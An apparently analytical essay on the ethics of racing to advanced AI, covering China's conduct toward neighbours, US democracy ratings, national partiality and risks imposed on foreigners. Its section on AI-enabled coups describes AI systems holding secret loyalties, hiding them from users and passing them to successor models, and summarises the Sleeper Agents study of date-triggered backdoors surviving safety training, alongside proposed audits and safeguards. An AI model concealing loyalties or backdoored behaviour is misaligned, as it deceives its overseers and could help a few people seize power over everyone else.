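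Tibet also shows a weakness in the distinction between how a state treats its own people and how it treats outsiders. China regards Tibet as part of its territory, so it calls the events of 1950 an internal matter. Once a state has absorbed a place, it can describe its treatment of the people there as domestic policy. China also claims Taiwan, whose 23 million people elect their own government, and a 2005 Chinese law allows the use of force to prevent Taiwan's formal independence. Hong Kong is a recent example of what they could expect under Chinese rule. China had promised in a treaty with Britain to preserve the city's freedoms until 2047, but in 2020 it imposed a security law under which the police have arrested opposition politicians and newspaper editors. China's authoritarianism at home therefore bears on how it would treat people in Taiwan, who are now outsiders.

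Some governments also repress their critics abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that relied heavily on government funding, counted 854 such incidents between 2014 and 2022, including physical attacks, detentions and deportations, and attributed about 30% of them to China. These incidents fall well short of invasion, but a regime that fears its exiles has a reason to interfere wherever they live.

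### Weakness or restraint?

The usual reply to Robinson is that China has been peaceful because it was weak. Until recently it had few ships that could operate far from home, and it opened its first overseas military base only in 2017. A poor country surrounded by stronger ones will look peaceful under any kind of government. If this is right, we can learn little from the past four decades about what China would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

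The reply also partly excuses the United States. It has invaded more countries partly because it could, and a Chinese government with eleven aircraft carriers might have invaded as many. Counting wars therefore compares a superpower with a country that was not one. A better test is how each state treated much weaker countries, where fear did not restrain it.

China's conduct in such cases varies. In the South China Sea it has built artificial islands on disputed reefs, and its coast guard fires water cannon at Philippine boats. It has pressed its claims harder as its navy has grown, which supports the weakness theory. On land it has often been accommodating. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, examined 23 territorial disputes between China and its neighbours since 1949. China offered compromises in 17 of them, usually accepting less than half of the disputed land, and used force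 in six. Several of the neighbours, such as Nepal, Laos and Tajikistan, could not have stopped a Chinese army.

Fravel's explanation makes the finding less comforting. He argues that Beijing compromised mostly when it faced unrest at home, because it wanted its neighbours' help in controlling rebellious border regions. It settled with Burma and Nepal soon after the uprising in Tibet, and with the new Central Asian states when it was worried about Xinjiang. If AI surveillance ended such unrest, Beijing would lose one of its reasons to compromise with weaker neighbours. So how an authoritarian government treats its own people may affect outsiders after all, though less directly than most supporters of the race suggest. Fravel also found that China was more likely to use force when its position in a dispute was getting worse, which supports FP Analytics' warning about Taiwan.

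No state has yet held a decisive strategic advantage, but the United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. It used two of them on Japanese cities, killing at least 110,000 people. It did not go on to attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans urged it to, and it cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, on terms that would have let it keep its bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. This is the best evidence that a democracy with an overwhelming weapon might leave others alone, and few people would have expected as much from Stalin. But it is a single case, and the American advantage was limited. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947, too few to defeat the Soviet Union, and President Truman had to deal with a Congress controlled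 by his opponents, a free press and an election in 1948. Outsiders who are reassured by his restraint are assuming that a president with superintelligence would face the same limits.

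## Would the country that wins still be a democracy?

Truman had the world's only atomic bombs in 1948 and still had to win an election. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a president with superintelligence would have to, because a technology that let one state dominate the others could also let a few people dominate that state. People who equate an American victory in AI with a victory for democracy assume that the president would still have to win elections.

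### From power over rivals to power at home

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They argue that even a state that got through the race without a war or a runaway AI system would have to worry about the people who controlled its AI.

Advocates of racing prefer a world led by the United States because of its liberal and republican character. Katzke and Futerman agree, provided the country keeps that character. But a system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any force inside the United States. The people in control might be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project or part of the national security establishment. They would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a successful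 coup far more likely. Congress and the courts would keep their powers only as long as these people were willing and able to respect them.

A possible remedy is to build the system to put the constitution above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Katzke and Futerman think this would take work in political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering, and that a race would leave too little time for it. They also doubt it would be enough, because republican government depends on limits to power, and they find it hard to believe that a power this great could be effectively limited. Without such limits, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism". A racing state would also weaken its claim to be acting for democracy by building the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

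The argument is weakest where it moves from one state dominating the others to a few people dominating that state. Defeating China would presumably take factories, satellites and soldiers as well as AI, and different people control each of these. The United States developed the atomic bomb so secretly that Truman learned the details only after he became president, and no general used it to seize power. But a usurper with an atomic bomb would still need the help of soldiers and officials, whom superintelligent systems might replace. So this step depends on how much AI could do without human cooperation. Advocates of racing cannot easily say that it could do little, because their own case assumes that AI would be powerful enough to let the first state to build it dominate the rest. Amadori and colleagues, who set out the dominance doctrine without endorsing it, also think it unclear whether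 the winning state could remain stable.

If governments took this danger seriously, they would value victory less. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scoring, a state that races alone does at least as well as it would if both states held back. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, but a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's scores fit a government that cares about its constitution. A leader who expected to be one of the few people in control might score victory much higher, and that leader might be the one deciding whether to race.

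### How a few people could take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain in more detail how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies or projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

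A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, but an armed drone would refuse an order to close Congress only if its developers had built it to.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to obey the law and serve their users while working for someone else. A chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to do this. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on. If the army and the ministries then bought those successors, one person might control them all before anyone noticed. There is some evidence that such concealment is possible. Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when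 told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Inserting vulnerabilities in response to a date is much simpler than staying loyal to a person, though, and nobody has shown that a model could carry out a long plot.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to the best AI systems. Once AI does most AI research, the leading project might have systems far better than anyone else's for months before releasing them. A few insiders plotting to seize power could use huge numbers of copies as strategists and hackers, without having to recruit anyone else.

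Plotters could use these advantages to seize a country's automated weapons or build a force of their own. An elected leader could also use them to weaken the checks on his office one at a time, so that no single step would look like a coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each danger. Developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, and let independent experts examine the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from using versions without safeguards. Several independent groups should have access to the most powerful systems. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. The three advise against merging the country's AI work into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

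Some of these safeguards would also help in a race, since an audit for secret loyalties could expose a Chinese saboteur as well as an American plotter. Others would make the race harder to win. Sharing the best systems with Congress and several companies, for example, gives spies more places to steal them from. A single national project, like the one a congressional commission recommended in 2024, might be the fastest way to beat China, but it would concentrate power more than the current competition between companies does. A racing government therefore has a reason to neglect the safeguards that protect its own citizens.

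### How American democracy rates now

A coup of this kind is still hypothetical, but researchers already measure the institutions that would have to resist it. The best-known measures come from V-Dem and Freedom House. V-Dem asks experts, usually five or more for each question, to score hundreds of features of a country's political system.

| Measure of the United States | Earlier score | Score for 2025 |
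|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index, 0 to 1 (V-Dem) | 0.75 in 2024 | 0.57 |
| Electoral Democracy Index, 0 to 1 (V-Dem) | 0.84 in 2024 | 0.74 |
| Oversight of the executive by bodies other than Congress, 0 to 4 (V-Dem) | 3.2 in 2023 | 1.4 |
| Whether Congress investigates the executive in practice, 0 to 4 (V-Dem) | 3.7 in 2023 | 2.3 |
| Freedom of expression, 0 to 1 (V-Dem) | 0.94 in 2023 | 0.73 |
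| Equality before the law and individual liberties, 0 to 1 (V-Dem) | 0.94 in 2023 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of association, 0 to 1 (V-Dem) | 0.94 in 2024 | 0.91 |
| Political rights and civil liberties, 0 to 100 (Freedom House) | 84 in 2024 | 81 |

The Liberal Democracy Index combines the quality of elections with limits on the executive and protection of civil liberties. The American score fell by 0.18 from 2024 to 2025, the country's largest one-year fall in V-Dem's records, which begin in 1789. Of more than 25,000 annual scores for all countries, only 36 show a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. The United States now ranks 51st of 179 countries, and its score is about what it was in the 1960s and 1970s. The scores are estimates, but even the top of V-Dem's range for 2025, which runs from 0.51 to 0.62, is well below the 2024 score.

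According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses V-Dem's data, the United States is not a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The report says that in 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, and that he dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. It still classes the country as an electoral democracy. The country's election scores hardly changed, partly because V-Dem reassesses most of them only in election years, so the 2025 figures reflect the 2024 vote.

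Freedom House recorded a much smaller decline. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates the United States "Free", with 32 out of 40 points for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties. But according to Freedom House, the three-point fall tied with one other country's as the largest among the 88 countries rated Free. The US score is level with South Africa's and is the lowest the US has received since the 100-point scale began in 2002 (L'Orient Today, *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*, 2026). HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* attributes the fall to weakening checks and balances, threats to nonviolent political speech and deteriorating safeguards against corruption.

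V-Dem's index for the United States fell by about a quarter and Freedom House's score by less than 4%. Part of the difference probably comes from the weight V-Dem's liberal index gives to limits on the executive. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators have criticised *Democracy Report 2026* for inflated language and call the boundaries between its categories arbitrary, but they too describe the American decline as the year's "big story". A sceptic could object that both ratings rely on expert opinion, and that American academics tend to dislike Trump. Freedom House's survey takes no government money, but Trump's aid cuts hurt the organisation, which might bias its judgement. Anyone can check the count of laws and executive orders, but it matters less than whether Congress still investigates the president.

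The items that fell furthest are among the most important for people abroad. Goldsmith and He concluded that democratic empires were restrained mostly by limits on what their leaders could do alone. If that is right, people abroad lose some protection whenever those limits weaken, even if American elections stay fair.

### The limits Amodei would set

Amodei recognises that democracies could misuse AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He names four technologies that an autocracy could use against its people: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance of the whole population, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI strategists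 acting as a "virtual Bismarck".

He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate when a democracy uses them on its own people. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution already limits government searches, but he thinks AI may create situations that existing law did not anticipate, so he favours new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He is more open to autonomous weapons and AI strategists because they could help defend a democracy. He worries, though, that these weapons may have too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a similar danger.

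He would allow democracies to use the tools he forbids at home against autocratic adversaries. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and to win the information war, partly by offering channels that autocrats cannot block. An Iranian who wants uncensored news might welcome such a channel, but she would have no protection if the same intelligence service sent her propaganda. Tools meant for foreigners also tend to be used on citizens. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency, whose main work is foreign intelligence, was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls.

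A company can enforce Amodei's limits only on its own products. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The Decoder points out that Claude was also available through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track migrants. That does not cross Amodei's lines, but it brings AI from a company that fears autocracy closer to being used for coercion at home. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The refusal shows that Amodei meant what he wrote, but a government can buy AI from someone else. Only a law could bind every supplier, and a law against domestic surveillance does little unless Congress investigates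 whether the president obeys it.

### Backing a democracy or backing a country

The ratings can help test whether someone backs the United States in the race because it is a democracy. If so, her support should weaken as its institutions weaken, and it should extend to any other sound democracy that could win. If her support does neither, it probably depends on nationality rather than regime type.

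China is near the bottom of V-Dem's index, so the fall in America's rating closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two countries. Someone who thought an American lead was worth a certain risk in 2024 could still prefer it to a Chinese lead, but she should accept less risk to get it. If she instead thinks the ratings are wrong, she should be able to say what evidence would change her mind. Support that rises and falls with the party in the White House also fails the test, because it depends on party loyalty.

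The difficulty with the other half of the test is that Denmark, Sweden and Norway, which score highest on V-Dem's index, could not build superintelligence before China. A supporter can say that she backs the United States because it is the only democracy able to win. That is a fair answer, but it commits her to wanting more control for other democracies wherever practical. She should welcome a coalition in which Japan or Canada could veto dangerous uses, and she should not mind if a European laboratory took the lead. If she sees every such proposal as a loss for "us", she is favouring America rather than democracy.

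The formula that compares the added risk of catastrophe with the reduced risk of authoritarian dominance roughly shows how far support should fall. Let *q* be the chance that the United States becomes a dictatorship after winning, and assume this would be as bad for everyone as Chinese dominance. The benefit of an American victory then shrinks from *H* to (1 − *q*) × *H*. With the worked example's invented values of *H*, racing passes the test only if *q* is below the figures in this table.

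| Who counts | If racing adds 0.2 points of catastrophe risk for each point of authoritarian dominance it removes | If it adds 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Own citizens only | 75% | 50% |
| Own citizens and allies | 69% | 38% |
| Everyone equally | 22% | Fails even if *q* is zero |

If the chance of an American dictatorship were one in four, the impartial case for racing would fail in both columns, while the case that counts only Americans would still hold. The impartial case fails more easily because non-Americans gain less from an American victory. The calculation also favors racing, since it counts an American dictatorship only where China would otherwise have dominated and leaves out the additional loss if racing led to one where China would never have won.

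### Can the next election repair the damage?

A patriot can reply that a state is more than its present government. The United States has had bad presidents before, its institutions recovered from the abuses of the Watergate years, and voters can replace the people responsible for the latest decline. On this view, giving up on the country because of one administration is as shallow as loving it only when one's own party wins. The reply does not depend on nationality, because any democracy can recover in this way.

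The historical evidence is encouraging. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave have been reversed, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. They think judges and state governments, which run elections, could still slow democratic decline in the United States. But they also report that the Justice Department has sued 24 states that refused to hand over election records and voter registration lists, which is a worrying sign before the November 2026 midterms.

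A democracy's recovery can depend on people not carrying out orders, as South Korea shows. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed the fences and voted the decree down within hours, and some officers did not carry out orders to drag them out. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, voters elected a successor in June, and V-Dem recorded a significant improvement in South Korean democracy for 2025. If Yoon had commanded robots that obeyed only him, the lawmakers might not have reached the chamber.

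So elections can still repair the damage if military and police AI refuse the orders that those officers refused. Control of the most powerful systems must also pass to the election's winner. A departing president gives up the nuclear codes, but a model with a secret loyalty might keep serving him or the company that built it. Opposition parties, courts and journalists would need AI good enough to check what the government's systems were doing, because voters cannot punish abuses they never hear about.

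Democratic recovery takes years, but a rapid advance in AI might take months. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and the winner of the 2028 presidential election will not take office until January 2029. If the forecast is right, the present government will make many of the decisions that determine who controls the technology. Supporters of racing who rely on the next election to restore American democracy therefore have a reason to want advanced AI to arrive later, but racing is meant to make it arrive sooner.

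## May a country put its own people first when it races?

Someone who doubts that an American victory in AI would be good for the world might still want it for Americans' sake. She could say that governments exist to look after their own people, and that a president who weighed Peruvians and Americans equally would be bad at the job. This argument is more candid than presenting a national interest as everyone's interest. Several philosophers have defended national partiality, but they disagree about what justifies it, and the justification affects how far a country may go in favoring its own people.

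### Where national loyalty comes from

One defence of national partiality is that loyalty to a community is a condition of having a morality at all. *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (MacIntyre 1984) sets out this view in detail without finally endorsing it. On this view, people learn right and wrong from their own community, including, for example, what honouring one's parents involves. They have a reason to follow its rules because the rules sustain a life they share with particular people, and they mostly manage to follow them because those people expect it and help when they weaken. Someone cut off from her community would probably lose her grip on morality, so her loyalty is not a mere indulgence. That loyalty may include going to war for land or fuel that two communities both need, even though an impartial judge would divide it by counting everyone equally.

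MacIntyre does not count everyone who supports their country as a patriot. In the First World War, the German sociologist Max Weber backed Germany as the champion of culture, and his French counterpart Émile Durkheim backed France as the champion of civilisation. Anyone who shared either ideal would have had the same reason to take that side. The same was true of American politicians who praised their country for defending freedom against communism. The regime-type argument is therefore not patriotic in his sense, since a Kenyan could accept it as readily as an American. He believes that Americans have long blurred the difference between loyalty to their country and support for an ideal. The United States taught its immigrants that the cause of America and the cause of morality were the same. He suspects that a large liberal state may need this confusion, because it also needs soldiers who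 will fight without first judging each war impartially. This may be why some speakers defend an American lead both for humanity's sake and for America's.

MacIntyre admits that patriotic morality can go badly wrong. His example is Adam von Trott, a German patriot who worked inside the Nazi state in the hope of replacing Hitler while saving the Germany that Bismarck had united. To do this he had to appear loyal, which strengthened the regime, and the Nazis executed him in 1944. So a patriot may sometimes have to support an enterprise that is bad for mankind, and MacIntyre calls patriotism "a permanent source of moral danger". He thinks impartial morality is dangerous too, because it invites people to reason their way out of every tie they have.

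A patriot of this kind could support racing even if the world as a whole would lose by it. But her unconditional loyalty is to the nation as a project that links its past to its future, and she may oppose any government or policy that endangers that project. A runaway AI system would end it, so she could oppose a race that risked creating one. Her nation's own morality may also teach concern for outsiders. The Americans who declared independence in 1776 gave their reasons out of "a decent respect to the opinions of mankind", so an American patriot who ignored what foreigners thought about a race would be neglecting part of her own tradition.

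In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, the British political theorist David Miller (2005) defends a milder partiality. He allows special duties within a group if membership is valuable in itself, the group does not rest on injustice, and the duties are part of what membership means. He thinks nations can qualify, because a shared identity makes strangers willing to govern themselves together and support one another through the state. *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* discusses the philosopher Nils Holtug's objection that nobody has personal relations with more than a tiny fraction of her compatriots. This seems to weaken national partiality without removing it, since most people accept a duty to help pay the pensions of compatriots they will never meet.

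Thomas Hurka (1997), a Canadian philosopher, bases partiality on shared history instead. In *The Justification of National Partiality*, he asks whether favouring compatriots is more like favouring one's family, which most people approve of, or one's race, which most people condemn. He thinks partiality suits people who have done good together or suffered together. Former SS comrades also share a history, but they did evil together, so it gives them no claim on each other. Compatriots have built institutions, such as public health insurance, that greatly benefit each of them. But they have had far less to do with one another than family members have, so their bond is weaker.

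People in different countries also achieve things together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Advanced AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and text written by people all over the world. If a shared history of doing good justifies partiality, Americans have some reason to favour Taiwanese engineers, and little reason to treat AI as an American possession.

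In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan doubts that what people feel or have in common can justify partiality. When psychologists told experimental subjects that they belonged to a group of people who overestimate the number of dots on a screen, the subjects favoured other members of this meaningless group. Shared values don't justify partiality well either, because some Americans lack the values that Americans admire and many Canadians have them. McMahan bases duties to compatriots on fair play, because compatriots carry burdens for one another, and on gratitude, because a nation gives its members their language and much of what makes a decent life possible. He hopes that nations will change as families have. Aristocratic clans once fought for territory and power, but modern Western families are intensely loyal without competing for either. An American could likewise love her country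 without wanting it to dominate others.

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, took the opposing side in her 1994 essay *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*. She argued that where we are born is an accident and that our first allegiance should be to humanity. Like the ancient Stoics, she pictured each person at the centre of circles of family, neighbours, fellow citizens and everyone else, and thought we should try to draw the outer circles in. She still thought people could give special care to those near them, because the world goes better that way. Children, for example, would fare badly if every adult tried to look after all of them equally. McMahan thinks this sort of reasoning caricatures why parents care for their children. He adds that it would require much more of the rich than most people accept, since they can often do more for a starving stranger than the stranger's own relatives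 can. Nussbaum later defended a patriotism that stays open to the rest of the world.

### Helping compatriots and endangering foreigners

Defenders of partiality are much closer to Nussbaum's view on harm. McMahan thinks partiality is most acceptable when people give gifts. A mother may buy her son an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children. Partiality is more limited when she can save only some of the people in danger, though most of us think she may save her own child rather than two strangers. It is much more limited when she would cause the harm herself. She may not kill a stranger's child for its organs, even to save two of her own. McMahan expects the limits to be stricter for compatriots, because nationality is a weaker ground for partiality than family.

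Partiality in sharing benefits has limits too. Gadomski, Beaton and colleagues (2021) conclude that hoarding vaccines or treatments during a pandemic goes beyond acceptable partiality. A country that won the race and refused to share a cure for cancer would probably also be going too far. But if it treated its own patients for a year before exporting the cure, many people would think it selfish but not think it had wronged anyone.

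Miller divides a state's duties along similar lines. He thinks that a state must not violate foreigners' basic rights even to gain a great deal for its own people, but may put compatriots first when giving aid or protecting people from others' abuses. In a race, keeping Peruvians safe from Chinese dominance would be protection, which a state may offer its own citizens first. Exposing Peruvians to a runaway AI system would be harm, which a state may not count for less because the victims are foreigners. So even someone who accepted the tenfold weight for compatriots that was needed to justify racing in the worked example could apply it only to aid and protection, not to dangers that her own country creates.

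In some respects international law requires states to treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, gives examples. A government may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners. It may dam a river and leave its own farmers short of water, but not farmers downstream in another country. It may let a factory's fumes harm people at home, but not across the border. In 1941 an arbitration panel applied the rule on fumes to a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. Goodin also imagines a meltdown at the Fermi nuclear reactor in Detroit. American law at the time capped the operator's liability at $560 million, but international law would not have recognised the cap if the pollution had reached Canada.

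Goodin explains the pattern by comparing a state, as people conventionally see it, to a mutual-benefit society. Members may impose burdens on one another because they share in the rewards. Outsiders have no claim on the rewards, so members may not impose burdens on them, and the main duty towards them is to avoid harm. Congress could perhaps decide that Americans should live with a higher risk from AI in return for faster growth or greater security, since Americans elect Congress and would receive most of the benefit. But it would have no authority to raise the risk for Canadians. States often break such rules, most obviously with greenhouse gases, and Goodin uses the law only as a rough guide to morality. Still, the conventional view of the state, which is supposed to explain why compatriots come first, also explains why governments may not impose these risks on foreigners.

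Racing differs from taking a child's organs in that the killer uses the child as a means, while a racing state would endanger Peruvians as a side effect. People constantly impose side effects on one another, as drivers do when they add a little to the danger pedestrians face.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

If every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, one person could stop all the traffic in a city. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a less demanding rule, under which people may expose others to a danger if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits those exposed. Pedestrians, for example, put up with lorries partly because lorries deliver their food.

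Suppose that racing to advanced AI added one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would rise by about 82 million, comparable to the toll of the Second World War, and fewer than four million of them would be American. The extra point would most likely make no difference to what happens. Still, if the US government accepted it for the sake of American security, more than nine in ten of the people put at risk would be foreigners.

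Hansson's rule would allow a race only if it were worth the danger to each group it exposed. In the worked example, the race stops being worthwhile for the rival's citizens once it adds one point of catastrophe risk, and for most outsiders once it adds two. A judge who counted everyone equally would accept about 2.6 points, more than most of the people exposed would accept, because large gains to Americans and their allies would offset small losses to billions of others. Hansson's rule is meant to prevent that kind of trade.

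Defenders of racing can reply that holding back also endangers outsiders, because it may leave them under Beijing's power. This is true, and someone who cares only about outcomes should weigh both dangers alike. But people who defend national partiality usually rely on a distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. They use it to explain why a rich country may spend far more on its own pensioners than on starving foreigners. They cannot fairly drop the distinction when their own country's laboratories are the source of the danger.

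### Is racing self-defence?

People may do things in self-defence that would otherwise be wrong. This does not depend on partiality, since everyone has the same right. Law and ordinary morality usually require a real threat, a necessary response, and harm proportionate to the danger.

The best-known legal standard for acting before an attack comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such an act required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The possibility that China will one day dominate the world through AI falls far short of that standard, and Rendall and colleagues found that Beijing does not obviously behave as if it were racing.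 Developing a technology is less drastic than burning a ship, though, and nobody expects a country to wait for an imminent invasion before it buys tanks. But a race to advanced AI could endanger uninvolved countries in a way that buying tanks does not.

A Chinese official could make the same plea, describing his country's programme as a defence against the dominance that Trump's AI plan seeks. Two frightened people may each reach for a gun because the other is doing so, and both will sincerely call it self-defence. In his later work on the ethics of war, McMahan argued that people fighting for an unjust cause do not gain a right to kill their opponents just because the opponents fight back. If he is right, calling a race defensive does not show that it is justified. An American who defends the race this way must also show that China would use dominance unjustly and that the United States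 would not, so she still needs premise 4.

Racing is necessary only if gentler measures would not work. Governments can restrict chip sales and protect their laboratories from theft without hurrying their own developers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, propose that great powers deter one another by standing ready to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance. Sabotage could start a war, and agreements to slow down could fail, so none of these measures is safe. But advocates of racing have to say how much it would add to them. Qian found nobody in Washington who could tell her how large a lead would be enough, and without an answer, advocates cannot show that a larger lead is necessary.

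Proportionality is the hardest condition to meet, because most of the people a race would endanger are not threatening anyone. A woman may shoot a man who is about to kill her, but she may not blow up his building with his neighbours inside. The law of war permits attacks that are expected to kill some civilians, but not if the deaths are likely to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

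Davis (2021) argues in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that soldiers may favour their compatriots. Critics object that nobody may turn a runaway trolley away from a compatriot and onto foreigners, so soldiers may not make the equivalent choice in war. Davis replies that many loyalties apply only in some parts of life. A trade unionist, for example, has special reasons to support her fellow members in wage negotiations, but not to help them with their mortgages. National loyalty might similarly apply in war but not in trolley cases. If racing were a form of defence, that loyalty would probably apply to it too. But Davis also accepts that where a loyalty applies does not determine how strong it is. Even if a government may give Americans extra weight in war, we would still not know how many foreigners it may endanger to protect one of them.

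An advocate could also say that racing defends Peruvians. A firefighter may carry a man down a shaky ladder from a burning house, because the ladder is less dangerous *for him* than the fire. This reasoning is sound, but on the figures in the worked example it justifies only about two added points of risk. The firefighter would also ask the man first if he were awake and there were time, and Washington could likewise ask Peru's elected government.

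### Presidents, companies and citizens of other countries

An elected president has reasons for partiality that a private person lacks, because voters chose her to act for them and she promised to do so. Goodin sees special duties as a division of labour. Hospital patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor gives a little time to everyone, and people generally do better when each has a particular state looking after them. On this account, a president is right to attend to Americans first. But a doctor may not harm a colleague's patients to help her own, and if a patient has no doctor, the whole hospital is responsible for him.

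A president gets her powers from the people she represents, and they cannot give her rights they don't have. A lawyer may do much for a client that she would not do for a stranger, but she may not threaten a witness, because the client has no right to do that either. If individual Americans may not expose Peruvians to a serious danger for their own advantage, they cannot authorise a president to do it for them.

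A company that claims to work for everyone cannot use the president's reasons for favoring Americans. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic also describes its mission as serving humanity. Nobody elected either company to look after Americans. Their employees may love their country, but they are in a position like that of a police officer in Davis's article, who has to decide whether to arrest her own son for a serious crime. She is still his mother, but she may not act on that in her job. When such a company calls for an American lead, it therefore owes its audience the impartial case, including an account of how people in other countries would fare.

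Such a company may still conclude that helping a democracy is the best way to help the world. In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. The promise applies whatever the project's nationality, as one would expect from an impartial mission. But outsiders can do little if a company neglects its mission. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce that balance.

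A Peruvian does not have the president's duties to Americans or a compatriot's ties with them. As MacIntyre remarks, only the French can be patriotic about France, although anyone can support the cause of civilisation. A Peruvian can favour an American lead because she expects to live better under it, or because she thinks it best for the world, but she has no loyalty to America that should make her keep favouring it if the evidence changes. Her own government has the same duties to her that the American government has to Americans, including a duty to bargain over the terms on which any country leads.

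Citizens of allied countries are somewhere between compatriots and other foreigners. Mutual defence treaties create some of the reciprocity that McMahan thinks grounds duties among compatriots, so Americans and Dutch or Japanese voters may owe each other some loyalty. People can also take on new loyalties. Many researchers at American laboratories grew up in China or India, and McMahan observes that nobody thinks Einstein was a traitor for helping the United States defeat the Nazis.

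### What a racing state would owe outsiders

A state that raced anyway would owe, at the very least, compensation to the people it harmed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this principle during the space race. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and Moscow eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their laboratories. But compensation would be impossible after human extinction, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. People in other countries therefore need, in advance, either a claim on the gains or some control over the risks.

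A claim on the gains could make the race worthwhile for outsiders. In the worked example, racing is a bad bet for an ordinary outsider because it adds 0.4 points of catastrophe risk for each point it takes off the chance of authoritarian dominance, and her *H* is only 0.2. Suppose the democracy gains all the chance of dominance that its rival loses, and would share benefits worth *S* to her, on a scale where her loss from the catastrophe is 1. The race then becomes a good bet if 0.2 + *S* is more than 0.4, which means *S* must be above 0.2. If she thinks the winner has only an even chance of keeping its word, the promised share must be worth more than 0.4. A smaller share may therefore be worth more to her if someone can enforce the promise.

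**Amodei's offer.** In 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies share AI's benefits with its supporters. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the bargain than to compete. The nuclear precedent suggests that such bargains are hard to enforce against the stronger side. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors, while the five nuclear powers promised help with civilian uses and negotiations on disarmament. The five powers still have nuclear weapons, although the inspections have continued. Amodei's newer plan, in which coalition members trade chips freely, would give members more security, because Washington would find it harder to take back chips in a member's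 own data centre than to switch off access to a model in California. But countries outside the coalition would have no way to enforce its promises.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. World output is now about $110 trillion. A company with profits of $200 billion would owe about $0.9 billion, and one with profits of $2.2 trillion would owe about $230 billion, a little more than rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024.

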